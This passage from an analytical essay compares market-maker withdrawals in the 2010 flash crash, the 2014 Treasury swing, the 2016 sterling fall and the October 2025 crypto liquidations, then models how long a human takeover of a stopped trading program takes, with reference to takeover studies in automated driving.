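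These figures measure how long firms were absent, not how long their operators needed. A firm might have been ready after two minutes and preferred to wait. Someone who restarted a program within seconds can hardly have worked through the questions above, and was probably approving a return that the program could already make. The times come from the firms' own accounts, and the range does not show how many firms were near either end. It does show that at most market makers, a person had to take a separate step to return to the market.

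### Whether the five-second pause turned the market

CME's safeguard detects stop-loss orders that would trigger one another. If executing them would move the E-mini by more than six points, the exchange's computer pauses trading for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. An auction then sets a single price at which trading resumes.

The argument that this pause ended the crash rests mainly on timing. Futures stopped falling almost exactly when it occurred, while many shares, which had no such safeguard, kept falling. Duffy believed the pause had helped the recovery and recommended similar safeguards for other markets. CME had an interest in that view, but the regulators also reported that prices stabilised when trading resumed. The explanation is also plausible because the pause broke the chain of stop-loss orders and gave buyers time to place orders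 before the next sale.

If the five-second pause worked this way, most of the response probably came from computers. That day, orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange reacted to a change in the E-mini price in Chicago after about 7 or 8 milliseconds. In five seconds, messages could have travelled back and forth more than 300 times, and a program could have cancelled its orders, recalculated its prices and submitted new ones. An operator who had just heard an alarm would barely have had time to read it. Someone who had been watching since 2:41 could have entered an order, but only if they had decided to buy before the pause began.

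The detailed timings make the pause look less decisive. The timings below come from Aldrich and colleagues, who took the two for the gap between futures and SPY from research by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen. The reopening price comes from Duffy's testimony.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:44:27 | Futures and SPY prices drift apart, so that traders could profit by buying one and selling the other |
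| 2:45:28 | CME stops E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes at 1,056.75 |
| About 2:45:48 | Prices turn clearly upwards |
| After 2:46:30 | The gap between futures and SPY reaches its widest, and stays wide for about three minutes |
| 2:53:33 | The gap closes |
| About 2:55 | Nasdaq orders for SPY again follow changes in the futures price |

Prices continued to drift down for about 15 seconds after trading resumed. They began to rise when the late reports of SPY trades also stopped for a few seconds. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that this interruption may have brought the fast market makers back by removing the conflicting prices. The CME pause might have caused the interruption, in which case the pause helped only indirectly. They describe this part of their work as preliminary.

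Duffy's testimony raises a different doubt. It mentions renewed buying at 1,056 before it mentions the pause, and says that the market then began to rise from its low. If events happened in that order, some buyers had returned before the pause began. But the wording can be read another way, and the market reopened only three-quarters of a point above its low.

The recovery also began before the large seller had finished. The fund group's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, or roughly 2,600 a minute. It sold the remaining 40,000 or so by about 2:51, at more than twice that rate, while the price was rising. So either new buyers arrived in large numbers or other sellers left. The five-second pause, which gave time to collect orders, could have contributed to both, but so could a price that looked cheap.

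The pause did not restore the connection between markets. For about three minutes during the recovery, SPY traded above the value implied by futures, at times by five index points or more. Arbitrageurs normally close such a gap at once. Aldrich and colleagues conjecture that many had reached their position limits after buying futures and selling shares throughout the decline, and that the gap remained until new firms arrived that were still able to trade.

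The pause probably helped, at least by halting the stop-loss orders, but one event is not enough to tell how much. The same safeguard had stopped E-mini trading several times in autumn 2008. A better test would compare those cases with similar falls that narrowly failed to trigger it. Even if the pause did help, it lasted only five seconds, so it is weak evidence that human judgement ended the crash.

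### The dispute over causes

Many people blamed high-frequency traders, and Kirilenko and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what these traders did in the futures market. They used data from only the three days before the crash to identify accounts that bought and sold throughout the day while holding small positions. They called the 16 busiest of these accounts high-frequency traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, market makers. They tested whether each group's buying and selling was related to price changes in the same way during the crash as before it.

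The relationship did not change significantly for the high-frequency traders as prices fell, but it did for the slower market makers, some of whom did not trade at all on 6 May. This counts against the idea that high-frequency firms caused the crash by suddenly changing their behaviour. It doesn't show that they stabilised the market, since their normal behaviour includes selling just before prices fall.

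The study used records of completed trades, which did not include orders that nobody traded against. A firm could have cut its resting orders by 90% and still shown the same pattern in its trades. The finding is therefore compatible with almost all the depth in the E-mini book having disappeared. It also applies only to futures, whereas the operators' accounts of pauses and manual trading concern shares.

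Aldrich and colleagues broadly support the regulators' explanation that a large sale took place when the market was already short of liquidity. They simulated a market with two high-frequency traders, who follow any run of price changes, and a third trader representing everyone else. When the third trader accounted for 80% of the activity, none of 100 simulations ended in a crash. When its share was 50%, 53 did. Adding selling pressure like that of the fund group raised the number of crashes to 2 and 68 respectively. The simulation suggests that the large sale made a crash more likely but that the absence of ordinary traders mattered more. However, its high-frequency traders amplify price moves by design, so it can't show that real ones did.

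In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large E-mini sell orders that he intended to cancel. This practice, called spoofing, makes other traders believe that more people want to sell. His program typically placed orders for 600 contracts at each of four price levels, starting at the fourth-best selling price. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, but the plea did not settle whether his orders had caused the crash.

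Aldrich and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that the sell orders had caused the crash. The order book did contain an unusual number of sell orders at those levels beforehand, but it had on several earlier days too, and no crash followed. Using 34 days of data, they estimated that adding 2,400 contracts there would lower the price over the next five seconds by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent). The price fell by about 500 basis points in the minutes before the pause. An expert for the government had used similar methods and found a significant effect.

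The estimate is an average, mostly from ordinary days, so it may be misleading near a tipping point like the one in the ten-firm example. Aldrich and colleagues accept that Sarao's orders could have driven some traders away and that nobody can disprove this afterwards. But the same is true of thousands of other orders that afternoon, which makes it hard to single out his.

Differences between exchanges may explain more about the second crisis than the first, since the E-mini traded on only one exchange. When a share moved sharply, the NYSE slowed trading to attract more orders, while other exchanges kept trading at full speed. Duffy argued that this sent sell orders to exchanges with fewer buyers. Others told the regulators that the slower trading had brought in buyers and softened the fall. Shortly before 2:40, two exchanges stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, which had the same owner as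 the NYSE, under a rule that allows this when another exchange repeatedly takes more than a second to respond. Nearly all exchange-traded funds had their main listing on NYSE Arca, which may partly explain why they accounted for so many of the extreme prices.

Faulty data could have made either crisis worse. The late SPY reports began more than a minute after the steep fall did, so they are unlikely to have started it, but they could have caused some programs to stop. They could equally have been a symptom, if brokers fell behind in reporting so many trades. Which explanation is right depends on which data feeds each firm's programs were using, and the firms have not made that public.

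## What other liquidity withdrawals have in common

The crash of 6 May 2010 had so many possible causes that it is hard to tell which mattered. Later withdrawals in government bonds, currencies and cryptocurrencies shared some of these causes but not others, so comparing the events narrows the list a little.

### US Treasuries, 15 October 2014

US government bonds, or Treasuries, form the most liquid bond market in the world. Banks and trading firms buy and sell the newest bonds on electronic order books and trade futures on them in Chicago. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at its current price, so the yield falls when the price rises.

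At 8:30 a.m. Eastern time on 15 October 2014, the US government published retail sales figures that were slightly worse than expected. The ten-year Treasury yield fell by 11 basis points in 25 minutes, although past reactions to such figures suggested a fall of about two. Market depth shrank over the next hour. Then, from 9:33, without any news, the yield dropped another 16 basis points in six minutes and regained most of that in the next six. The bond's price rose by roughly 1.4% and then fell back.

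*The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2015), a report by staff from five US agencies, found that depth around the time of the swing was about a fifth of its average for that time of day, while trading volume was six to ten times normal. Anyone trading $100 million of the ten-year bond at once, a large but not unusual amount, would have had to accept prices far from the best one.

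Trading firms and banks reduced their risk in different ways. Trading firms, which use their own money and rely almost entirely on automated systems, offered smaller quantities but kept their spreads tight. The spread in ten-year futures averaged 1.2 ticks (a tick is the smallest price step) that day, compared with 1.05 on calm days. Banks widened their spreads and, for short periods, offered few or no bonds for sale on the electronic order book. As a result, while prices were rising, trading firms supplied about 80% of the orders at the three best price levels and banks supplied less than 15%.

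The trading firms also helped move the price. Some of their programs sold to buyers as the price rose, as a market maker would, while others bought aggressively. The agencies checked whether this buying was hedging and found that most of it added to the programs' existing positions. The same group of firms can therefore supply most of a market's liquidity and also put much of the pressure on that market.

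The group's trading was also concentrated, with ten of the 37 trading firms accounting for 94% of its trading in the bonds. Dividing one by the sum of the firms' squared shares gives the number of equally large firms that would be just as concentrated. For the ten largest firms, that number was a little over four, so a change of settings at one or two of them could have affected the whole market.

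Some participants switched off their automated quoting and traded by hand or by telephone to reduce their risk. The agencies did not report how many did this, for how long or with what result. But if the purpose was to take less risk, manual trading probably reduced liquidity further.

The price stopped rising and began to fall at about 9:39, when several large sell orders became visible. Traders in Treasury futures can see only the ten best price levels on each side of the book, and these orders had been outside that range until the price rose towards them. Most of them never traded. Buyers, or their programs, may have reacted to seeing so many sellers, but the timing could also be a coincidence.

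The agencies found no single cause. There was no giant mistaken order, stop-loss orders played little part, and no exchange halted trading. Prices moved quickly but without large gaps between trades. BIS reported that liquidity still took about a week to recover.

### Sterling, 7 October 2016

The pound fell 9% in 38 seconds, starting just after midnight in London, when few people trade sterling. Between 00:07:03 and 00:07:11, it dropped from $1.2600 to $1.2494 on the main platform for trading between dealers. About £252 million changed hands in those eight seconds, nearly all of it from traders selling pounds at whatever price they could get. This drop was steep but orderly, and spreads hardly changed. Nobody has established who started the selling. The *Financial Times* article about Brexit that early reports blamed appeared at 00:07:13, after the fall had begun.

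The second stage began at 00:07:15 with the ten-second pause in CME's sterling futures. The pound was at $1.20 by 00:07:34 and reached $1.1491 on the same platform seven seconds later. The futures market was of little help during this stage. Just after the first pause ended, the futures price hit its daily lower limit, and for two minutes nobody could trade below $1.2217. CME then halted trading for two minutes, reopened with a lower limit, and paused again for ten seconds at 00:11:57. Futures traded normally for only 32 of the 292 seconds between the start of the first pause and the end of the last.

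A dealer who relied on futures had therefore lost both a source of prices and a hedge. The displayed futures price may also have been misleading, because futures could not go below $1.2217, while the pound traded between $1.20 and $1.22 between 00:08 and 00:09.

Much of the selling was probably triggered by the fall itself rather than by anyone's opinion of the pound. The Bank of England collected data from 12 large banks on their clients' orders and on the sterling the banks would have to sell to stay hedged. A fall to the night's low could have triggered up to £3.5 billion of such sales, compared with just over £2 billion traded on the main dealer platform and CME together in the ten minutes around the crash. Actual sales may have been lower, since banks have some choice about when to hedge. But the potential selling diminished at about the prices where the pound stopped falling, so the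 market may have turned because the forced sellers had finished, not because market makers had regained their confidence.

In the third stage, liquidity slowly returned. By about 00:20, the pound had settled 2.2% below its starting level, but spreads stayed wider than usual for the rest of the night.

The BIS thought that inexperienced staff might have amplified the fall in sterling and delayed its recovery. It was early morning in Asia, and at some institutions the staff on duty had less experience of sterling, lower risk limits and less knowledge of which algorithms suited the conditions. Some traders also worried that regulators might later question trades made so far from the previous price. The BIS's explanation is plausible, but it comes from conversations with market participants. A proper test would compare firms with and without experienced sterling traders on duty that night.

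Firms that stopped trading stayed out of the market for two to 30 minutes. Some systems restarted automatically once conditions stabilised, but many needed a manager to override the stop. A firm that stopped at 00:07:15 and stayed out for only two minutes returned more than a minute and a half after the low. Many institutions told the central banks that they were content to have stayed out, even though they could have profited by buying pounds at the low.

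### Crypto, 10 October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges are open around the clock. On 10 October 2025, they forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions in about 1.6 million accounts within a few hours, the largest such event on record (Garcia Seuma, 2026, *Where does the criticality live?*). The positions were in perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow a cryptocurrency's price and have no expiry date.

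These contracts let traders take large positions with little money. Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 to take a $10,000 position in bitcoin. A 10% fall in the price would use up the $1,000, so the exchange sells the position a little earlier, perhaps after a fall of 9%. The exchange makes this forced sale, known as a liquidation, at whatever price is available in the order book. If many traders hold similar positions, one liquidation can push the price down far enough to cause the next.

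Accounts of the trigger differ. White, in *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown*, puts President Trump's announcement of a 100% tariff on China at 4:50 p.m. If that is Eastern time, it is 20:50 UTC, when the steepest fall began. Amberdata's *How 3.21b vanished in 60 seconds* dates the tariff news almost six hours earlier and attributes the fall at 20:50 to a collapse in the value of collateral. The times may refer to different announcements. Both explanations could also be true, since the news could have started the selling and falling collateral values could have made it worse.

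The trouble with collateral centred on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, and on USDe, a token meant to be worth one dollar. Kaiko's *When October Surprise Meets Crypto Liquidity Drought* (2025) describes pricing problems on Binance that added to the stress. If an exchange values collateral only by the price on its own order book, a shortage of buyers there can make a trader appear insolvent even when the token still sells for nearly a dollar elsewhere. Binance later reimbursed customers $283 million.

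### Auto-deleveraging

An exchange has to close a losing position even when nobody wants to buy it. OtterSec's *Auto reverse-engineering the Hyperliquid risk engine, with some agentic help* describes how this works on Hyperliquid, an exchange that records its trades on a public blockchain. The exchange first sends an ordinary market order. If that fails and the trader's remaining funds fall below two-thirds of the required minimum, a backstop fund takes over the position. If the fund cannot keep the exchange solvent, auto-deleveraging closes the position against traders who bet the other way.

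In the example above, suppose the price drops 12% before the exchange can sell. The trader has lost $1,200 but put up only $1,000, leaving a $200 shortfall. The exchange picks another trader with an equal-sized bet on a fall and closes both positions at $9,000, the value at which the first trader's $1,000 runs out. The second trader makes $1,000 instead of $1,200, which covers the shortfall. The exchange doesn't need a new buyer, because every futures contract already has a trader on each side.

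*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2026) estimates that more than 95% of trading in perpetual futures takes place on exchanges that use the same formula to choose which profitable traders' positions to close first. These exchanges multiply each trader's percentage profit by the trader's leverage, which is the size of the position relative to the money behind it. A trader with a 60% profit and leverage of ten scores 6, and one with a 90% profit and leverage of three scores 2.7, so the exchange closes the first trader's whole position before closing any of the second's.

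Staff shared out such losses by hand until the exchange Huobi introduced auto-deleveraging in 2015. In traditional markets, clearing houses still largely depend on human decisions, and disputes go to court. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) compares the method with the nickel crisis of March 2022, when the London Metal Exchange suspended trading and cancelled completed trades. Lawsuits followed, and confidence in the exchange suffered. A formula published in advance leaves less room for claims of favouritism, but winning traders have still threatened to sue.

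The automatic method is faster. On 10 October Hyperliquid used it repeatedly between 21:16 and 21:27 UTC, and Chitra puts the total closed at $2.1 billion. No committee could have worked through so many accounts in 12 minutes. But the formula was not very precise. By Chitra's estimate, winning traders gave up $45.0 million to $51.7 million more profit than was needed to cover the losses.

*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026), an analysis of Hyperliquid's public records centred on bitcoin, found that most of the forced selling never reached the order book. After 20:50, the backstop absorbed 63% of the forced selling. In the worst minute, 21:19, the exchange had $641 million of positions to sell, of which the order book took $64 million and the backstop $576 million.

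This may be why the chain reaction inside Hyperliquid was weaker than many accounts of the crash suggest. Garcia Seuma estimated how much forced selling lowered the price and how much more forced selling that drop would cause. In the first half-hour, $100 million of forced sales lowered the price by about 0.33%, which set off roughly $20 million more. That caused another $4 million, and so on, for a total of about $124 million. The total would have grown without limit only if each $100 million of forced sales had caused at least another $100 million.

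The calculation covers only one exchange. A forced sale on Hyperliquid also lowers prices on Binance, where it can cause liquidations that push prices down on Hyperliquid again. Feedback across the whole market could therefore have been much stronger.

### What the crypto market makers did

Market makers supplied much less liquidity on 10 October. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* reports that the amount of bitcoin on offer at the best prices fell by more than 90% on important exchanges. CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations* cites a finding by the analytics firm Coinwatch that major liquidity providers withdrew completely.

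Sepper (2026) gives the most detailed figures in *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)*, using Hyperliquid data that show which account placed each order. Sepper applied the concentration measure described above to resting orders. The average contract had the equivalent of 8.7 equally large liquidity providers at 18:00 UTC, 2.8 at 21:00 and 6.9 at midnight. This fits a mass withdrawal followed by a fairly quick return, but the measure would also fall if a few firms added orders while the others did nothing.

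Sepper's figures for depth (orders within 1% of the current price) suggest that most of the liquidity had gone before the forced selling began. Total depth across all contracts fell from $1.12 billion on the morning of 9 October to $742 million a day later and $284 million at 20:00 on 10 October, 50 minutes before the steep fall started. If the times are right, the forced selling can't have caused most of the withdrawal. However, some of the figures are inconsistent, as the largest depth Sepper gives for a single contract is more than twice the largest for the whole exchange. The order of events therefore needs to be confirmed with other data.

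Auto-deleveraging gave market makers a further reason to leave. cryptonewz (2026) explains that they usually hedge their coins by selling the same amount of perpetual futures. A firm that owns 100 bitcoin and has sold futures on the same amount neither gains nor loses when the price falls. If the exchange closes 60% of the futures because they are profitable, the firm has 60 unhedged bitcoin in a crashing market. It then has to sell them into a thin order book or accept the risk of holding them, and either way it is less able to buy from anyone else.

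On Hyperliquid, this can't explain the first withdrawal, because the number of effective providers had already fallen to 2.8 by 21:00 and auto-deleveraging didn't start there until 21:16. It may have delayed the return, though. Lim (2026), in *Two-Regime Liquidity Recovery After a Perpetual Futures Liquidation Cascade*, followed five Hyperliquid contracts for 23 days. Spreads returned to within 1.2 times their earlier levels on all five, but on four of them the quantity at the best prices ended at 66% to 79% of its earlier level.

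Public data do not show how many firms stopped automatically, how many stopped because a person decided to, or whether anyone had to approve their return. Research on auto-deleveraging has mostly not examined these questions. For example, *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) replays the Hyperliquid event under different rules but assumes that market makers would have behaved the same way under all of them.

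### Smaller cases from 2026

At 23:00 UTC on 27 July 2026, the price feed for a perpetual future on SK Hynix, a South Korean chip maker, dropped from $1,131.40 to $890.14 within a minute, and then to $872.25. Allium's *A 24/7 Equity Perp on Hyperliquid Liquidated $59M in Minutes* (2026) calls it a technical anomaly. The liquidation system treated the price as real and closed $59 million of positions, and the backstop mechanism forced 100 accounts on the winning side out of the market, as Sandmark's *Hyperliquid Market Operator To Reimburse SK Hynix Perp Liquidation Losses* reports. The company that runs this market promised to reimburse traders.

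An integrity pause is designed to catch moves like a 21% drop in one minute. In the SK Hynix case, a system caused harm by not pausing to check a false price, and people had to repair the damage with refunds. Pausing can also cause harm, as it did in 2010 when many firms stopped to check prices that were real.

Perpetual futures on shares can also keep trading when trading in the shares is halted. South Korean chip stocks crashed in July 2026, and the Seoul exchange halted trading several times. *What Korea's chip crash showed about Hyperliquid's equity markets* (Armani, 2026) found that the SK Hynix contracts on Hyperliquid traded through these halts, with thin order books. The halts gave investors in Seoul time to think, but anyone with a leveraged position on Hyperliquid could still be liquidated, with no live share price to check the contract price against.

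### The episodes compared

| | 6 May 2010: US futures and shares | 15 October 2014: US Treasuries | 7 October 2016: sterling | 10 October 2025: crypto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Large automatic sale in a nervous market | None found; weak sales data an hour earlier | Heavy selling of unknown origin | Disputed: tariff news, falling collateral or both |
| Duration | About 20 minutes until most prices were near normal | 12 minutes | 38 seconds to the low, about 13 minutes until prices settled | Most forced selling on Hyperliquid within 30 minutes |
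| Who withdrew | Many market makers, some completely | Trading firms cut size; banks widened prices or stopped offering bonds | Banks, trading firms and retail brokers | Market makers, mostly unidentified |
| Halts | Five seconds in futures; none across the market | None | Repeated halts in futures, none on the main currency platforms | No common halt |
| How trading resumed | Most market makers needed human action, after seconds to hours | Trading never stopped; some firms traded by hand | Firms returned after 2 to 30 minutes, many by management override | Trading continued; spreads recovered, but depth only partly |

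In all four cases the market was short of liquidity before the worst moment. Sterling's fall, the yen's sudden rise in March 2011 and the South African rand's fall in January 2016 all came at quiet hours. Using data from the days before the sterling crash, BIS estimated that a price swing of a given size widened spreads about seven times as much at night as during the day, though with a wide margin of error. The Treasury market moved at a busy hour, but depth there had been shrinking since 8:30.

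An operator cannot tell from a thin market when trouble will start. Garcia Seuma looked for warning signs before seven crypto crashes between 2022 and 2025, including the one in August 2024, when investors abandoned trades financed with borrowed yen. No measure worked every time. Price movements became more persistent before five of the crashes but not before the other two, which both followed sudden tariff news. The balance between aggressive buying and selling became steadier before all six crashes for which there was data, but the effect was too weak to use as an alarm.

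Three of the episodes involved heavy selling with little regard for price: the fund group's algorithm in 2010, banks hedging options in 2016, and liquidations in 2025. In the Treasury episode, however, trading firms drove much of the move by choice and the price rose, so a flash event does not require forced selling.

Reliable reference prices also disappeared in the same three episodes. In 2010 the public feed mixed old and new prices for SPY, in 2016 the futures market stopped, and in 2025 the price of a collateral token on one exchange was a poor guide to its value. In 2014, bond and futures prices stayed closely linked throughout, which may help explain why trading remained continuous and the price moved by only about 1.4%. But Treasuries are normally much less volatile than shares or cryptocurrencies, so their smaller move is weak evidence for this explanation.

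Automatic exit followed by manual return is well documented only for 2010 and 2016. Some Treasury traders switched to manual trading in 2014, but it is unclear how they switched back, and there is almost no evidence either way for 2025. This is too little evidence to call the pattern a general feature of liquidity withdrawals.

In one clear case, human action helped to end a crisis. When the Swiss National Bank removed its cap on the franc in January 2015, automated firms stopped quoting and the franc rose by about 41% in 20 minutes. The central bank then began to trade within a range of prices, which gave others the confidence to return. Many traders used the telephone until they had adjusted their electronic systems. However, a central bank can create its own currency and does not need to make a profit, so this case is weak evidence of what an operator at an ordinary firm could do.

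### Withdrawals that caused no crash

All these episodes are known because prices moved violently, which makes withdrawal look more dangerous than it may be. Suppose market makers pull back sharply 200 times and a crash follows four times. Someone who studies only the four crashes will find a withdrawal before every one, although 98% of withdrawals were not followed by one. The real numbers are unknown, but withdrawals do occur without a crash. In April 2025, most of the depth in the E-mini book disappeared without a crash like the one in 2010.

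Studying only flash events adds another bias. By definition, prices in these events mostly recover, so firms that stopped trading look too cautious in hindsight. The franc gave back more than 60% of its rise within another 20 minutes but remained well above its old level, and a dealer who had kept selling francs near the old price would have lost heavily. An operator has to decide whether to keep trading before knowing whether prices will recover.

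Comparing an event with ordinary days partly solves this problem. The agencies that studied the Treasury market also examined 16 other days, four of them volatile. Large orders like those of 15 October were common on the other days and usually did not move prices much, so they were unlikely to be the cause. Self-trading, in which a firm's programs trade with each other, did stand out. It made up 14.9% of trading in the ten-year bond while the price was rising, compared with 5.6% on the other days, but the agencies could not tell whether it had contributed to the move.

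A better method is to start from the interruptions and then see what happened to the market. *AIDA* (2026) does this for outages of AI services, using records of automated trading on blockchains. It counted 183 liquidations of borrowers' collateral during the outages, compared with about 769 in similar periods without outages. The programs that carry out liquidations may not have been running, or prices may have been calmer during the outages, since a liquidation also requires a fall in the value of the collateral.

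## How long a human takeover takes

A takeover has four steps. The operator has to detect that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do and act. The takeover succeeds only if the four times add up to less than the time in which the harm occurs:

detection + diagnosis + decision + action < time to harm

Suppose an operator needs 5 seconds to notice an alarm, 60 to confirm that the prices are real, 30 to get approval to trade and 20 to enter the first quote. The takeover takes 115 seconds in total. That would have been fast enough to matter in the E-mini crash of 2010, when the steep fall lasted about four and a half minutes, but not in the sterling crash of 2016, when the steep fall lasted 38 seconds. Even if the operator could notice the alarm and enter the quote instantly, confirming the prices and getting approval would still take 90 seconds.

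Engineers apply the same test to cars that hand control back to the driver. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* adds up the time the driver needs to react, take hold of the controls and steady the car. The time available is the distance to the hazard, minus a safety margin, divided by the car's speed. With a 20-metre margin, a car travelling at 25 metres a second has four seconds when it is 120 metres from an obstacle. If the driver needs longer, the system strengthens the warning and starts to brake or steer on its own.

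A similar calculation works for a runaway trading program. If a firm can afford to lose $5 million, has lost $1 million and is losing $40,000 a second, it has 100 seconds to stop it. The operator can't make this calculation for a program that has stopped, because the time to harm then depends on how much other people still want to sell and how many competitors are still quoting, neither of which the operator can see.

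The sum also applies only if the steps happen one after another. Two people working at the same time can finish a 60-second check of the data and a 90-second check of the firm's positions in 90 seconds. Acting late can also have some value, since an operator who returns halfway through a price fall may still help the people who sell in the second half.

### What lengthens each step on a trading desk

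Operators notice quickly when a program stops completely and sounds an alarm. They take longer when it keeps quoting but in smaller sizes or at worse prices, because no single moment marks the change. They can also miss a problem entirely for a while, as happened at the firm that became insolvent in 16 seconds in 2003 and took 47 minutes to find out.

Diagnosis is probably the longest step in most cases, because operators have to answer questions like those raised in 2010, such as whether the prices were real and what had caused the fall. Some answers depend on other people, such as exchange staff who are taking calls from many firms at once.

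How long the decision takes depends largely on who has the authority to make it. A trader who may restart a program at a tenth of its normal size can do so immediately. If only a manager can approve the restart, the firm has to find the manager and explain the situation, and prices may change meanwhile. In the sterling crash, many programs needed a manager's override.

To act, the operator has to cancel any orders the program left behind, open a manual trading screen, set a price and size, and arrange a hedge. If the hedging market has halted, the operator may have to decide again.

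### How many securities people can cover

A fast takeover is of little use if it covers only a few securities. If n traders can each handle k securities at once, the share of S securities they can cover is at most nk/S. For example, if a firm had 1,000 securities and ten traders who could each handle five, they could cover at most 10 × 5 / 1,000, or 5%. Covering half the securities would take 100 traders.

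The value of k depends on how busy the market is. Suppose a trader can revise ten quotes a minute and each security needs two revisions a minute, so that k is five. Trading volume rose nearly tenfold in the crash of 2010. If message volume rises tenfold and the need for revisions rises with it, each security needs 20 revisions a minute and k falls to 0.5. It then takes two traders to keep up with one security, and the ten traders together cover five securities, or 0.5% of the list.

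This is close to a worst case, because many messages concern orders far from the best price and don't require a new quote. Traders can also quote wider spreads and revise them less often. If prices move like a random walk, the average time before the price leaves a given band is proportional to the square of the band's width. Suppose the tenfold rise in messages comes with a tenfold rise in the variance of price changes per minute. A trader can then return to two revisions a minute by making the band √10, or about 3.2, times as wide. A two-cent spread would become about 6.3 cents. Human traders can therefore maintain their coverage in a busy market, but their customers get worse prices.

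The share of securities may also understate how much of the firm's usual business the traders cover. If they choose the 50 most active securities, they may cover far more than 5% of it. But those securities generate the most messages, so k is likely to be lowest for them.

Each additional security a trader has to cover lengthens the delay. If each further security in the example of the 115-second takeover takes 20 seconds to price and enter, the trader's fifth quote appears after 195 seconds. Accenture's share price collapsed in about three minutes in 2010, so a trader who started when that fall began and reached Accenture fifth would have been too late.

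### Price moves faster than human reaction

Some price moves are over before a person could finish even the first step. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, argued that markets behave differently at such speeds because people can no longer intervene. Their preprint, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), describes a search of US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for events in which a price moved at least ten times in one direction, by more than 0.8% in total, in less than 1.5 seconds. Henrichs and colleagues later used nearly the same definition. The search found 18,520 events, an average of more than ten per trading day.

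Johnson and colleagues compared these durations with two human limits. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities a person needs about a second to notice a signal and react. About ten times as many events lasted 100 to 200 milliseconds as lasted 900 to 1,000 milliseconds.

Johnson and colleagues based their claim about a change in behaviour on the sizes of the events. Price changes over longer periods roughly follow a power law, in which large moves become rarer at a steady proportional rate. Events that lasted more than a second fitted this pattern well, but the fit broke down as they included shorter events, at around 650 milliseconds for falls and 950 for rises. They concluded that machines set prices alone below this range and together with people above it.

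Johnson and colleagues attribute the change to crowding. In their model, each trader buys or sells according to a rule based on the last m price moves, and there are 2^(m+1) effectively different rules. With 100 traders and m = 3, there are only 16 rules, so about six traders share each one and act together. With m = 9, there are 1,024 rules and most traders act alone. If everyone trades at every step, the typical price fluctuation, by the paper's formulas, is about 14 to 20 units in the crowded market and 9.5 in the varied one. Fast programs have little time to process past prices, so Johnson and colleagues expected them to behave like the traders in the crowded market.

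### Disputes over the cause

A single trader can also cause such an event. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, examined 5,140 events from four volatile months and traced 68% of them to intermarket sweep orders. These orders trade immediately on one exchange, provided the sender also takes the best quotes on the others. US rules protect only the best price on each exchange. Suppose exchanges A and B both have buyers at $20.00, the next buyer on A is at $19.60 and the next on B is at $19.99. A trader using sweep orders to sell a large amount can take the $20.00 buyers on both exchanges and then sell on A at $19.60, although someone on B would have paid 39 cents more.

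Johnson and colleagues had argued against a regulatory cause because rises and falls were about equally common. That is evidence against rules that apply only to falling prices, such as restrictions on short selling, but sweep orders can push prices up or down. However, the order type doesn't show whether a person or a program sent the order, since a fast program can use sweep orders as easily as a person can. Golub and colleagues also could not classify 28% of the events.

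Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, found 5,529 events in large US shares in 2007 and 2008. A single market order moved the best price by at least 0.5% in nearly 60% of them, and by enough to meet the 0.8% threshold alone in more than 40%. A person could have sent such an order, so an event too fast for people to react to can still have a human cause.

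Braun and colleagues had timestamps accurate only to one second, which makes it hard to tell one large order from several small ones. But Henrichs and colleagues used much finer timestamps for 2014 and 2021 and still found single jumps of more than 0.5% in a large share of events. They argue that many of the events occurred when there was too little trading for programs to have triggered one another. This favours a thin order book as the explanation over programs reacting to one another.

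*Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events* (Desagre, Laly and Petitjean, 2025) found no evidence that high-frequency traders start extreme price shocks, but it did find that they add to the imbalance once a shock is under way. The results depended heavily on how the paper identified the events, which is a reason for caution about all these counts. *V-shapes* (Flora and Reno, 2025) uses another method, which looks for sharp moves that reverse, and reports that flash crashes have become more frequent over the past decade.

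The evidence that crowding is the main cause of these events is fairly weak, and the match with a grandmaster's reaction time may be a coincidence. Even so, an operator cannot react to a half-second event, whatever caused it. The average event in the sample that Golub and colleagues studied lasted 413 milliseconds. The cause matters more for prevention, because if large orders in thin books cause these events, limits on order size and price would help more than attempts to make programs less alike.

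### Measured takeover times in cars

Researchers have measured human takeovers most thoroughly in automated driving. In a typical experiment, a person sits in a driving simulator and reads or watches a video while the car drives itself. The system then asks the person to take over, and the researchers measure how long the person takes to start braking or steering.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some of the differences have obvious parallels on a trading desk:

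| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 second faster |
| Driver able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |
| Sound added to or replacing a purely visual alert | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Driver holding a device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Long time limit instead of short | 1.35 seconds slower |

The comparisons for sound and anticipation come from five or fewer studies each. The effect of the time limit shows that takeover time depends on drivers' willingness to act quickly as well as their ability. The slowest average, almost 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown and therefore little reason to hurry. The average was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. Some trading firms' long absences may have a similar explanation, since a firm that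 is content to stay out has no reason to return quickly.

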